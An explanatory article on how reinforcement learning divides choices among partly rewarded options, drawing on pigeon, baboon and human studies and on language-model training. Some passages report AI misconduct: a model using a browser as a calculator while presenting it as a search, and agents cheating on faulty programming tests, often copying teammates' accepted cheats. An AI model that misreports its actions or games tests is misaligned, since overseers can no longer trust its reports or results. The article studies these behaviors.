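# How reinforcement-trained policies divide behavior among partly rewarded options

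## The question and the three possible outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries a behavior, receives a reward or nothing, and becomes more or less likely to repeat it. The learner may be a pigeon, a person, or a computer program such as the language model behind a chat assistant. Its *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each behavior in a given situation. In the simplest case, only one behavior is rewarded, and the policy moves toward it. Often, though, several behaviors are rewarded, each only some of the time, which psychologists call *partial reinforcement*. The question is how the learner will then divide its behavior among them.

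Suppose a learner chooses between option A, which gives one point 70% of the time, and option B, which gives one point 30% of the time. After long training, its choices could settle into roughly one of three patterns.

| Outcome | Share of A | Share of B | Average reward per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in proportion to reward | 70% | 30% | 0.58 |
| A small leftover of B | about 95% | about 5% | 0.68 |
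| Collapse onto A | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.70 |

Choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per choice. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, used the same 70/30 split to test people and baboons. They call the proportional pattern probability matching and anything between it and exclusive choice of A over-matching. Moving from 70/30 to 95/5 gains ten points per hundred choices, while dropping the last 5% of B gains only two more, so reward alone gives a fairly weak incentive to stop choosing B entirely.

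That remainder can have more than one cause. It is usually called *leftover exploration*, meaning that the learner still picks B occasionally because its designers built in some random variation or because training ended before the learner had stopped picking B. *Collapse* means that nearly all the probability ends up on one option, or a few, even though others are also rewarded. The learner may not settle on the best option, because early rewards for picking B can lead it to stop trying A. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), chat models choosing between two equally good options mostly stuck with whichever they had picked first.

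This question matters to AI developers mainly because of *off-target behavior*, which is behavior they did not intend, whether or not training sometimes rewarded it. For example, OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Safety researchers often predict what a model will do from what training rewards. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, rival theories of what will drive capable AI systems are all justified by the claim that the proposed motivation would produce behavior that reinforcement learning favors. When training partly rewards several behaviors, that claim alone is not enough to predict how much of each will remain.

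### Schedules, and two meanings of "matching"

The answer depends partly on how rewards arrive. In a *ratio schedule*, each choice of an option is rewarded with a fixed probability, however often the learner chooses it. In an *interval schedule*, a reward becomes available after a varying time and stays available until the learner next chooses that option. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) trained rats on both in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*. On one of their ratio schedules, one lever press in twenty produced food on average. On the interval schedule, pressing faster did little to speed up the next pellet.

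The 70/30 example as first stated is a ratio schedule. It becomes an interval schedule if a reward appears at A with probability 0.7 and at B with probability 0.3 in each round, and each reward stays until the learner collects it. If the learner last visited B *n* rounds ago, the chance that a reward is waiting there is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 30% after one round, 51% after two and 76% after four. A learner that takes A every round finds a reward there 70% of the time, so by the fourth round a visit to B is more likely to be rewarded. This is why, as *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* points out, it is sensible on such schedules to choose even a much poorer option occasionally. Ordinary language-model training is closer to a ratio schedule, since the reward for one kind of answer does not build up while the model gives another kind.

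Two ideas with similar names come apart at this point. The *matching law*, which *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* traces to Richard Herrnstein's work with animals, says that the share of choices given to an option equals the share of all obtained rewards that came from it:

N_A / (N_A + N_B) = R_A / (R_A + R_B)

where N counts choices and R counts rewards actually collected. *Probability matching* means choosing an option as often as it is the rewarded one, hence A 70% of the time if A pays 70% of the time. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, warn against confusing the two, and a little arithmetic shows why. On the ratio schedule, a learner that makes 70 choices of A and 30 of B collects on average 49 rewards from A and 9 from B. A's share of the rewards is then 49/58, or 84%, while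 its share of the choices is 70%. Probability matching therefore breaks the matching law.

A learner that always chooses A gets all its rewards from A, which satisfies the matching law exactly. So would a learner that always chose B. Sakai and Fukai put the law in an equivalent form, in which every option the learner keeps using must return the same average reward per choice. On a ratio schedule, A returns 0.7 and B returns 0.3 whatever the learner does, so only exclusive choice satisfies the law. The matching law then predicts 100/0 where probability matching predicts 70/30. On an interval schedule, B becomes more likely to give a reward the longer it goes unchosen, so the returns can become equal and the law predicts a lasting spread of choices. Evidence that animals follow the matching law is therefore no reason to expect a language model to keep choosing B 30% of the time on a ratio schedule,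 which is what probability matching predicts.

### A language model as a policy over answers

A language model takes in a text, the *prompt*, and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With its *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed, the model therefore gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) treats the model as a policy, written p(y | x), the probability of the whole answer y given prompt x.

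A and B are then usually kinds of answer, each covering many different texts. Suppose A is solving a programming problem properly and B is writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. B's share is the total probability of all answers of the second kind.

Developers supply the reward in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons, and training makes answers that score highly on that model more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. For example, a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the submitted code against tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes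 that this removes the need to collect human comparisons or train a reward model.

Such a program normally gives the same answer the same mark every time, but a kind of answer can still be partially reinforced. If a model guesses whenever a question is hard, and 30% of its guesses are right, then guessing is rewarded 30% of the time.

Many RLVR systems turn these marks into training signals with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model produces a group of *rollouts*, which are complete answers or runs (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question). Each rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in rollouts with positive scores more likely and the tokens in rollouts with negative scores less likely.

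Suppose a group of ten contains seven answers of kind A and three of kind B, and five of the A answers and one of the B answers earn a point. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each answer that earned a point has a normalized score of about +0.82, and each of the others about −1.22. The B answer that earned a point is reinforced exactly as much as each A answer that did. The two kinds differ only in how often they earn a point, which becomes apparent over many groups.

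If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the scores are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes that such a group contributes almost nothing to the update, no matter how many of its answers were wrong. A group also offers no direct comparison between A and B if it contains no B answers. When the model gives a B answer only 1% of the time, this happens in about 53% of groups of 64.

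Many recipes also use a *KL penalty* to keep the new policy near a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a strength β, so a smaller β holds the policy less tightly. The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference chose A and B equally often, moving to 70/30 gives a divergence of 0.08, moving to 95/5 gives 0.49, and moving to 100/0 gives 0.69. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, so it is worth checking whether a given model was trained with one.

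### Three things called "allocation"

A finding that a model "does B 30% of the time" may describe at least three different patterns of behavior, and we can't distinguish them from the overall percentage alone.

The 30% may be fixed in the trained weights. Someone who sends the same prompt in many fresh conversations then gets B in about 30% of them. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran this kind of test on refusals, sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models twenty times each. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew more than one kind of decision. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. The shares also depend on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of prompts drew mixed decisions at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one, although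 the weights were the same. (Even the 5.1% is partly noise from the hardware and from the model that judged the answers.)

Shares can also change within one conversation, with the weights fixed, because the earlier text is part of the situation the policy responds to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who could read a shared record of teammates' work, 94% cheated when the record showed an accepted cheat, and 4% cheated when it showed only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and followed the rule in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

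The evidence that this is fast learning from reward is mixed. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed models their earlier attempts along with the rewards, then flipped, randomized or removed the rewards. Performance improved by about as much in every version. Showing the attempts without rewards raised the rate at which one model reproduced them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Labels did matter in Vaid's experiments, where adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But copying remained common, and both sets of results suggest that seeing a behavior can raise its share even without approval.

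A model that sees its earlier choices can produce the expected overall share without choosing randomly. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models had to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. At 50/50, with their earlier choices in view, five of them came within a few points of an even split, but they did it by switching on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which made the next choice close to predictable. Independent coin flips would switch about half the time.

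In the remaining arrangement, the choice depends only on the prompt, with no need for randomness or history. A model may always do A on 70% of prompts and always do B on the other 30%, which again averages to 70/30. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation between prompts from random variation with a standard identity, in which the total variance of a model's scores equals the variance between questions plus the average variance among repeated answers to the same question. If B appears 1% of the time overall, the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. This variance is entirely within prompts if each prompt has the same 1% chance of producing B, and entirely between prompts if one prompt in a hundred always produces it. Real models fall in between. Larsen found mixed decisions on most requests for copyrighted text and very stable ones on self-harm.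 In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

A policy that has collapsed onto one option per prompt can look like probability matching if each prompt is run only once. If reinforcement learning trains the policy to always choose A on most prompts and always choose B on the rest, a single run of each prompt will produce a mix of A and B. Running each prompt repeatedly would show that the policy makes the same choice every time on that prompt.

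Suppose a developer sees B in 10 of 1,000 test conversations. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of producing B, a user who gets B and asks again will almost always get A, but someone who runs the model a hundred times has a 63% chance of seeing B at least once. If B always appears on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, a user with one of those prompts will get B however many times they ask, and the overall rate will rise to 10% if those prompts become a tenth of the traffic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that risk is often concentrated in the few prompts most likely to produce the behavior. If B becomes more likely once it has appeared in a conversation, tests that always start a new conversation will underestimate its rate in long sessions or among agents that read one another's output. The developer can begin to separate these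 cases by repeating each of the ten prompts many times in new conversations, then running ordinary prompts with an example of B already in the conversation.

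## Pigeons on two keys and people guessing between two lights

The matching law comes from an experiment with three pigeons, published in 1961. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, Herrnstein gave each bird two keys to peck, a red one on the left and a white one on the right. Each key had its own interval schedule, so food might be available at one key, both or neither, and a successful peck gave the bird four seconds' access to grain. Herrnstein kept the combined rate at about one reward every 90 seconds and varied only each key's share. In one arrangement, each key provided food every 3 minutes on average. In others, the average intervals were 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, or 1.8 and 9 minutes, or one key provided food every 1.5 minutes and the other never did.

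For 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys, no peck could produce food. Researchers call this a *changeover delay*. The birds spent at least 17 sessions on each arrangement with the delay, collecting 60 rewards per session, and Herrnstein calculated the shares from the last five sessions. A key's share of the pecks stayed within about 8% of its share of the food, and the deviations followed no regular pattern.

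The close fit depended on the delay. Without it, two of the birds got about 66% of their food from one key but gave that key only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein attributed this to food sometimes arriving on the first peck after a switch, which rewarded switching itself and so led the birds to divide their pecks almost evenly. He also suggested that a longer delay might make the birds favor the richer key even more than matching predicts.

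Other experiments have often found shares less extreme than the law predicts, which psychologists call *undermatching*. In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, for example, rats with two levers on interval schedules preferred the lever that supplied more of the reward, but by much less than the law requires. In 1974 William Baum allowed for such deviations by adding two parameters to the law:

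N_A / N_B = b × (R_A / R_B)^s

As before, N counts choices and R counts rewards collected. The *bias*, b, is any preference unrelated to the rewards, such as favoring the left side, and equals 1 if there is none. The *sensitivity*, s, measures how strongly the division of choices follows the division of rewards. With s = 1 and no bias, the equation is the original law, and at s = 0 the rewards make no difference. Animals on interval schedules typically have a sensitivity of around 0.8. At that sensitivity and with no bias, if A supplies seven rewards for every three from B, the ratio of choices is (7/3)^0.8, or about 1.97, which gives 66% A and 34% B instead of 70/30. Herrnstein's two birds tested without the delay would have had sensitivities of about 0 and 0.35 if neither had a bias.

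### The same law on ratio schedules

In these experiments, the 7:3 ratio describes rewards already collected. In the example from the previous section, 70% and 30% are the chances of reward per choice, and only exclusive choice satisfies the law, as a short calculation confirms. Let x be the share of choices that go to A. For each choice made, A then supplies 0.7x rewards on average and B supplies 0.3(1 − x). With these figures, the matching law becomes:

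x = 0.7x / (0.7x + 0.3(1 − x))

The denominator simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4x. Multiplying both sides by it and collecting terms gives 0.4x(x − 1) = 0, so x must be 0 or 1.

Always choosing B satisfies the equation, but a learner is unlikely to keep doing so because any trial of A yields more reward. Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009), in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*, capture this by treating each choice as the move of a separate player who cares only about that choice's reward. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own move. Always choosing A is the only equilibrium on this schedule, and Loewenstein and colleagues report that behavior in long experiments usually converges to it.

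Undermatching changes the result slightly. If q is the ratio of A choices to B choices, the ratio of rewards is (7/3)q, and the generalized law with no bias becomes q = ((7/3)q)^s. Apart from the two exclusive solutions, this gives q = (7/3)^(s/(1 − s)). With a sensitivity of 0.8, the exponent is 4 and q is about 30, which means 97% A and 3% B on a ratio schedule. The same sensitivity produced 66/34 when food was divided 7:3. Sensitivity would have to fall to 0.5 to produce 70/30 on the ratio schedule. This is an extrapolation, since the 0.8 figure comes from interval schedules, but it shows one way that a few B choices could persist without deliberate exploration.

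The evidence from animals is consistent with this. In 1975, Herrnstein and Loveland found that pigeons choosing between two ratio schedules moved toward choosing only the better one when the schedules differed enough. Saldana and colleagues tested baboons on the 70/30 task. The baboons' choices looked like probability matching at first, but they had largely switched to A by the second block of 240 trials. Halfway through the 2,400 trials, they were choosing A more than 95% of the time.

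### Melioration, and whether matching maximizes reward

The matching law describes where behavior settles but not how it gets there. Herrnstein and his colleagues proposed a process called *melioration*, in which the learner compares the average return from each option and shifts toward whichever has the higher average. In Loewenstein and colleagues' version, the change in the probability of choosing an option is proportional to that option's average return minus the overall average return.

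On the 70/30 ratio schedule, A always returns 0.7 per choice and B always returns 0.3, so the shift toward A continues until the learner stops choosing B. On an interval schedule, B's return rises as the learner visits it less, and the shift stops once A and B return the same amount per choice, which is the matching condition. The same simple process can therefore lead to exclusive choice on a ratio schedule and a lasting mixture on an interval schedule.

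Psychologists argued for years over whether animals match because they meliorate or because matching yields the most reward. The interval version of the 70/30 example, in which each reward waits until the learner collects it, shows why this was hard to settle. If the learner picks B at random with probability q in each round, a visit to B yields a reward with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q), and a similar formula holds for A.

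| Share of A | Share of B | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.700 |
| 84% | 16% | 0.734 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.715 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.643 |

The matching law is satisfied when choices split about 84/16, where a visit to either option is rewarded about 73% of the time. This split also earns the most reward for a learner choosing at random. An animal that matches on this schedule could be meliorating or maximizing, and its choices alone would not show which.

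The two theories make different predictions when one option is on a ratio schedule and the other on an interval schedule. Suppose choices of A are rewarded 70% of the time on a ratio schedule, while B keeps its interval schedule. Melioration stops when choices of B are also rewarded 70% of the time, which happens when B takes about 18% of the choices. The average reward is then 0.70, no better than always choosing A. A learner that chose B only 8% of the time would average about 0.71. The lower share does better because each extra visit to B makes the other visits to B less likely to be rewarded. Melioration depends on the average return from B, but maximizing depends on the *marginal* return, which is how much one more visit adds to the total.

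Experiments that paired an interval key with a ratio key supported both sides. In earlier work, according to *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules*, pigeons matched and preferred the interval key, although maximizing requires a preference for the ratio key. The thesis simulated a range of preferences on a computer and found that the matching relation held for all of them. On those schedules, matching was therefore weak evidence of what the birds were trying to achieve, and their preference for the interval key was more informative.

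*Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (1983) used a procedure in which responses to one option counted only toward that option's ratio requirement, while responses to the other counted toward both. The pigeons favored the option that advanced both requirements, as maximizing predicts. Prelec (1982), by contrast, argued that insensitivity to marginal returns undermines both the idea that animals maximize their rate of reward and broader theories in which they maximize some kind of value.

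Matching lost little reward in the example above, but it can lose much more. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss a model of addiction in which a person chooses each day whether to take a drug. The more often the person has taken it recently, the less pleasure both the drug and everything else provide. With their parameters, matching leads the person to take the drug on 80% of days, for an average reward of 0.34. The best fixed rate is 20% of days, which would give an average of 0.52. Even at that lower rate, taking the drug gives more immediate reward on any given day, so a learner that compares only immediate returns will drift back toward 80%. People shift toward the better rate when experimenters explain how present choices affect later rewards.

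Herrnstein later summarized his position in *Rational Choice Theory*, saying that behavior settles where average returns are equal, which maximizes reward in some environments and not in others. On the 70/30 ratio schedule, melioration and maximizing both lead to always choosing A, because one choice has no effect on the reward from later choices.

### Removing an option or pairing it with another

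The schedules also affect what happens when an option disappears. Prelec and Herrnstein (1978), in *Feedback functions for reinforcement*, trained four pigeons with a ratio schedule on the left key and equal interval schedules on the center and right keys, then covered the center key in some sessions. Many formal theories of choice assume that the pecks that had gone to the center key would divide between the other two keys in the same proportion as before, which is known as the constant-ratio rule.

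The matching law instead predicts that all the freed pecks should go to the left key. The left key is a ratio key, so it returns the same amount per peck however often the bird pecks it. The right key is an interval key, and if it remains in use, it must settle at that same return, which fixes the rate of pecking on it. On average, covering the center key removed 48 pecks per minute, while the left key gained 40 and the right key 7. The left key's share relative to the right key rose in 19 of 20 comparisons between neighboring sessions, and every bird reversed its preference at least once.

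When an option is paired with a new alternative, its share of choices depends on its reward rate and also on what it was paired with before. *The active time model of concurrent choice* describes an experiment by Belke in which pigeons learned two separate pairs of interval schedules. One pair delivered rewards every 20 and 40 seconds on average, and the other every 40 and 80 seconds. When Belke put the two 40-second options together for the first time, the birds preferred the one that had been the better option in its original pair by about 4 to 1, although both had delivered rewards at the same rate. Several other laboratories found a preference in the same direction.

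### People predicting a light

In the human version of the problem, a person predicts on each trial whether a green or a red light will come on. In the first experiments of the 1950s, researchers noticed that when green came on 70% of the time, people tended to predict green about 70% of the time (Koehler and James, 2014, *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*). If the order is random, this gets 58% of predictions right, while always predicting green gets 70% right.

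People guessing between two lights get more information than Herrnstein's pigeons did. One light always comes on, so a person who wrongly predicts green also learns that red would have been right. Loewenstein and colleagues note that probability matching may last only when learners get this "regret" signal, and may otherwise be a passing stage in learning.

Group averages can also make probability matching look more common than it is, since an average of 70% can come from some people always choosing A and others choosing at random. Saldana and colleagues classified participants by their choices in the last 60 trials. Among 20 people who completed 240 trials with two options, five maximized, six fell between matching and maximizing, and nine matched or chose close to randomly. With three options paying 70%, 15% and 15%, twelve of 20 maximized and only one matched.

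Several explanations have some support. Koehler and James favor the idea that people form an expectation for the whole sequence, seven greens and three reds in ten trials, and then make their predictions fit it. They tested this with ten pairs of cups. For each pair, the roll of a ten-sided die had determined which cup hid a dollar coin. Participants knew that the die had seven green faces and three red, and they made all ten guesses before seeing any result. Matching was still one of the two most common strategies. When the experimenters later described matching and always choosing green, more than 40% of those who had matched said the second was better.

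A further experiment compared ten rounds of a single game with one round each of ten different games, all with 70/30 odds. The variety made it harder to think of the rounds as one sequence. The share of participants who matched the odds exactly fell from 38% to 3%, and the share who always chose the likelier outcome rose from 44% to 70%. These participants knew the odds in advance, so their matching did not come from gradual learning by reward.

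Another explanation, which Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) argue for in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, is that people match because they search for patterns, even in random sequences. If the lights did follow a predictable sequence, a person who had worked it out would predict green 70% of the time and always be right. Gaissmaier and Schooler gave participants a random sequence followed by one with a real pattern. Those who had matched in the random part were more likely to find and use the pattern. This explanation also fits the result with three options, since having more possible sequences makes the search harder and people more likely to abandon it.

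Koehler and James reply that this association doesn't show that the search causes matching. In one of their experiments, some participants saw 40 colored marbles one at a time, while others heard only the totals, 30 green and 10 red. Some then predicted the next 20 marbles one by one, and others stated how many times they would guess each color. People with no sequence to search matched as much as the rest. Koehler and James also point out that a person could keep predicting green while watching for a pattern. Pattern search may well sustain matching in some people, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

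### Money, feedback and long training

Low stakes might explain this behavior, since an error in these experiments usually costs a few cents at most. Saldana and colleagues removed that cost. In one version, participants who chose wrongly had to correct the answer and then received the reward anyway, so every strategy earned the same amount. People behaved much as they had before, which suggests that they had not been choosing A because of the small payments.

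The same change had a large effect on baboons. Once errors no longer reduced their reward, most settled into choosing the same side of the screen regardless of which shape appeared there, and only two of 13 were still maximizing at the end. The animals did not spread their choices in proportion to how often each shape was correct.

Payment combined with feedback seems to matter for people. In *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention*, participants divided their attention between two sources, one of which was three times as likely to be useful. By late in the second session, the 17 who received payment and feedback had moved beyond matching toward maximizing, while the 15 who received neither had moved toward an even split. Because the experiment varied payment and feedback together, it does not separate their effects.

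The best-known evidence for maximizing comes from Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002). They paid participants for correct predictions and, after every 50 trials, told them how well they had done and how well the best strategy would have done. Koehler and James report that six of 16 participants maximized in an experiment of 300 trials, and eight of 12 in one of 1,800 trials. They find it striking that so many people took so long to adopt the better strategy despite repeated hints that it existed.

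Long training alone may help less. When Saldana and colleagues doubled their experiment to 480 trials, 13 of 39 people maximized in the two-option task, compared with five of 20 before, and performance did not clearly improve over the second half. Shanks and colleagues may have found different results partly because their participants trained for much longer and regularly saw their scores compared with the best possible score.

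These experiments also don't show whether people stopped choosing B completely. Shanks and colleagues counted participants as maximizing if they chose the better option at least 50 times in a row. Someone with an independent 95% chance of choosing it on each trial would almost certainly produce such a run in 1,800 trials, and would have about a 73% chance of doing so in 300. Saldana and colleagues' category allowed up to three choices of B in the last 60 trials. Both studies can distinguish a 70/30 split from a strong preference, but either could classify someone who still chose B a few percent of the time as maximizing.

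Feedback affects people's predictions even when they already know the odds. Koehler and James describe an experiment by Newell and Rakow in which participants were told all the probabilities before they began. Those who then saw the result of each prediction shifted more toward predicting the likelier outcome than those who did not. Studies have also found that watching outcomes without making predictions does not improve later choices. Koehler and James suggest that ordinary reinforcement explains the shift, since predicting the likelier outcome earns reward more often. On this view, people start matching because of how they think about the sequence, and reward gradually moves them away from matching.

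This probably isn't true in every case. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes most of the behavior to continued exploration and overweighting recent outcomes, and *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* (2013) proves that some reinforcement rules can produce matching by themselves. A 70/30 split in a person's choices could therefore come from a deliberate plan or from the way they learn, and only the second would be a reason to expect the same split from a simple learning program.

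### When the rewards stop

A behavior's share of responses while rewards continue does not determine how long it lasts after they stop. Psychologists call the decline of a behavior after its rewards stop *extinction*. In many experiments, behavior rewarded only some of the time has lasted longer in extinction than behavior rewarded every time, a finding called the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*.

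One explanation is that the end of intermittent reward is harder to notice. If a behavior has always been rewarded, a single failure is a clear sign that something has changed. If it has been rewarded 70% of the time, as A is, three failures in a row have about a 3% chance of happening while the schedule is still running. For B, which is rewarded 30% of the time, ten failures in a row are about as unlikely. Another explanation is that the learner has often received a reward after a run of failures, and so has learned to keep going.

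Less reward does not always make behavior more persistent. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* compares a behavior's resistance to change with the mass of a moving object, and treats that resistance as the product of the behavior's history of reward. Research in this tradition generally finds that richer reward makes behavior harder to disrupt by means other than extinction, such as feeding the animal beforehand. Extinction is a special case because stopping the rewards also changes the situation itself, and the change is greatest for an animal that had been rewarded every time. If B made up 5% of a learner's choices at the end of training, we could not tell from that figure how many unrewarded attempts it would take for B to disappear.

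## Simple learning rules on two options

The simplest programs that learn from reward store the probability of choosing A and adjust it after each result. On the 70/30 ratio schedule, rules that look similar can produce very different behavior. One produces a lasting 70/30 split, another settles on one option, occasionally the wrong one, and a third chooses B less and less often, but its probability of choosing B never reaches zero.

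### Linear rules

Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let α be a step size between 0 and 1. The *linear reward-penalty rule* treats a failure of one option like a success of the other. If A earns a point or B fails to earn one, p moves a fraction α of the way toward 1. If B earns a point or A fails, p moves the same fraction of the way toward 0. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a rewarded choice of A raises p to 0.55, and an unrewarded one lowers it to 0.45.

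On the 70/30 schedule, the chance that p moves toward 1 is 0.7p + 0.7(1 − p), which is 0.7 whatever p is. p is therefore a running average of events that favor A 70% of the time. It keeps fluctuating around 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 when α = 0.1, but over many choices the learner picks A 70% of the time.

This looks like probability matching, but only because the two payoffs happen to add up to 1. If f_A and f_B are the rates at which the options fail, the average change in p is

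α × [f_B(1 − p) − f_A p]

which is zero when p = f_B / (f_A + f_B). For the 70/30 schedule, this is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7), or 70%. If the options pay 0.7 and 0.5, it is 0.5/(0.3 + 0.5), so the learner settles at 62.5% A and 37.5% B. A split in proportion to the payoffs would be 58/42. If the options pay 0.2 and 0.1, the learner chooses A only 53% of the time, even though A pays twice as often. The rule balances the number of failures from each option, and two options that usually fail look much alike.

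*Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean* (Thathachar and Oommen, 1983) describes this as the only rule then known whose average choice probability follows an ergodic Markov chain, so it approaches the same value wherever it starts. That value does not depend on the step size. At α = 1, the rule becomes "win-stay, lose-shift", in which the learner repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches after one that was not. *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding* (Szlak, Aberg and Paz, 2021) notes that this strategy alone can produce probability matching.

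The outcome changes if the learner ignores failures. Under the *linear reward-inaction rule*, a rewarded choice still moves p toward the chosen option, but an unrewarded choice leaves p unchanged. The average change in p is 0.4αp(1 − p), which favors A whenever p is between 0 and 1. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) prove in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* that this learner always ends up choosing a single option, and that with a constant step size there is always some chance that the option is B.

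This can happen because every reward from B multiplies A's probability, p, by 1 − α, so p falls geometrically during a run of them. Suppose α = 0.5 and the learner starts at 50/50. The first reward has a 0.3 probability of coming from B, and if it does, p falls to 0.25. The second then comes from B with probability 0.56, which would cut p to 0.125 and raise the probability that the third comes from B to 0.75. These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that the product of all of them stays above zero. The learner has about a 9% chance of getting every reward from B, and it can also end on B after a few early rewards from A.

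Smaller steps reduce the risk of ending on B. For a learner that starts at 50/50, this risk is below 3.6% at α = 0.01 and below 0.4% at α = 0.001, according to a bound that Lamberton and colleagues prove, and the true chances may be much lower. Steps that shrink over time can remove the risk entirely. If step n is C/(n + C), the learner always ends on A if C is at most 1 divided by B's payoff, or about 3.3 here. According to *How fast is the bandit?*, a larger C makes learning faster up to that limit, beyond which the learner can fail. Szlak and colleagues offer a proof that the reward-inaction rule always reaches the best option, but for constant steps this conflicts with the result of Lamberton and colleagues.

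Szlak and colleagues also blend the two rules by letting failures count for less than rewards. With small steps on the 70/30 schedule, a learner whose response to failure is half as strong as its response to reward settles at about 77/23. If the response to failure is only 7% as strong, it settles at about 95/5. More training does not eliminate the remaining 5%, because A sometimes fails even when p is close to 1, and each of these failures lowers p. When Szlak and colleagues fitted the blend to people's choices in nine versions of a two-option task, people differed in how far they leaned toward matching, and these differences were consistent across the versions.

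### REINFORCE with one logit

Training a language model changes its weights, which produce numbers called *logits*. A function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities. For two options, one logit z is enough:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the log odds of choosing A. The policy chooses A 50% of the time at z = 0 and 95% of the time at z = 2.94. Let q = 1 − p be the probability of choosing B.

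The average reward on the 70/30 schedule is 0.7p + 0.3q, or 0.3 + 0.4p. A small increase in z raises p at the rate pq, so it raises the average reward at the rate 0.4pq. The learner cannot calculate this slope directly because it does not know the payoffs. *REINFORCE*, a basic *policy-gradient* method, estimates the slope from experience. After each choice, it multiplies the reward by the slope of the logarithm of that choice's probability. The slope is q for A and −p for B, so with learning rate η the updates are:

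- after choosing A, z increases by η × reward × q;
- after choosing B, z decreases by η × reward × p.

The learner chooses A with probability p and earns 0.7 on average when it does, and it chooses B with probability q and earns 0.3. The average change in z is therefore η(0.7pq − 0.3pq) = 0.4ηpq, which is the true slope multiplied by the learning rate. Since q falls at the rate pq as z rises, the average change in B's share per update is

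dq/dt = −η × 0.4 × q²(1 − q)²

where t is the number of updates. Late in training, 1 − q is close to 1, and the equation becomes dq/dt ≈ −0.4ηq². This means that 1/q grows by about 0.4η with each update, so that

q ≈ 2.5 / (ηt)

B's share therefore follows a *power law*, in which ten times as much training reduces the share to about a tenth. The decline is slow because the learner gets less and less information from its choices. When q is small, the learner usually chooses A, which barely moves z, and rarely chooses B, which can move z much more.

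The table shows B's share for a learner that starts at 50/50 with η = 0.1, following the average equation and ignoring random variation.

| Updates | B's share if the options pay 0.7 and 0.3 | B's share if they pay 0.07 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.26% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.26% |

The payoffs in both columns have the ratio 7:3, yet after 10,000 updates B's share is about eleven times as large in the second column. How fast B's share falls depends on the difference between the payoffs, which is 0.4 in the first column and 0.04 in the second. Options paying 0.9 and 0.5 would produce the same average path as options paying 0.7 and 0.3. In the first column, B's share passes 30% after about 90 updates, so a developer who stopped training then would see what looks like perfect probability matching, even though more training would push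 the share toward zero. Under this rule, a leftover share of 3% depends on how long training lasted, how large its steps were and how far apart the payoffs were, so it does not mean that B earned 3% of the rewards.

The starting policy also affects how long learning takes. A learner that starts with B at 99% takes about 2,700 updates to reach 50/50, and about as many again to bring B down to 1%. A behavior that earns more reward can therefore stay rare for most of a training run if it was rare at the start.

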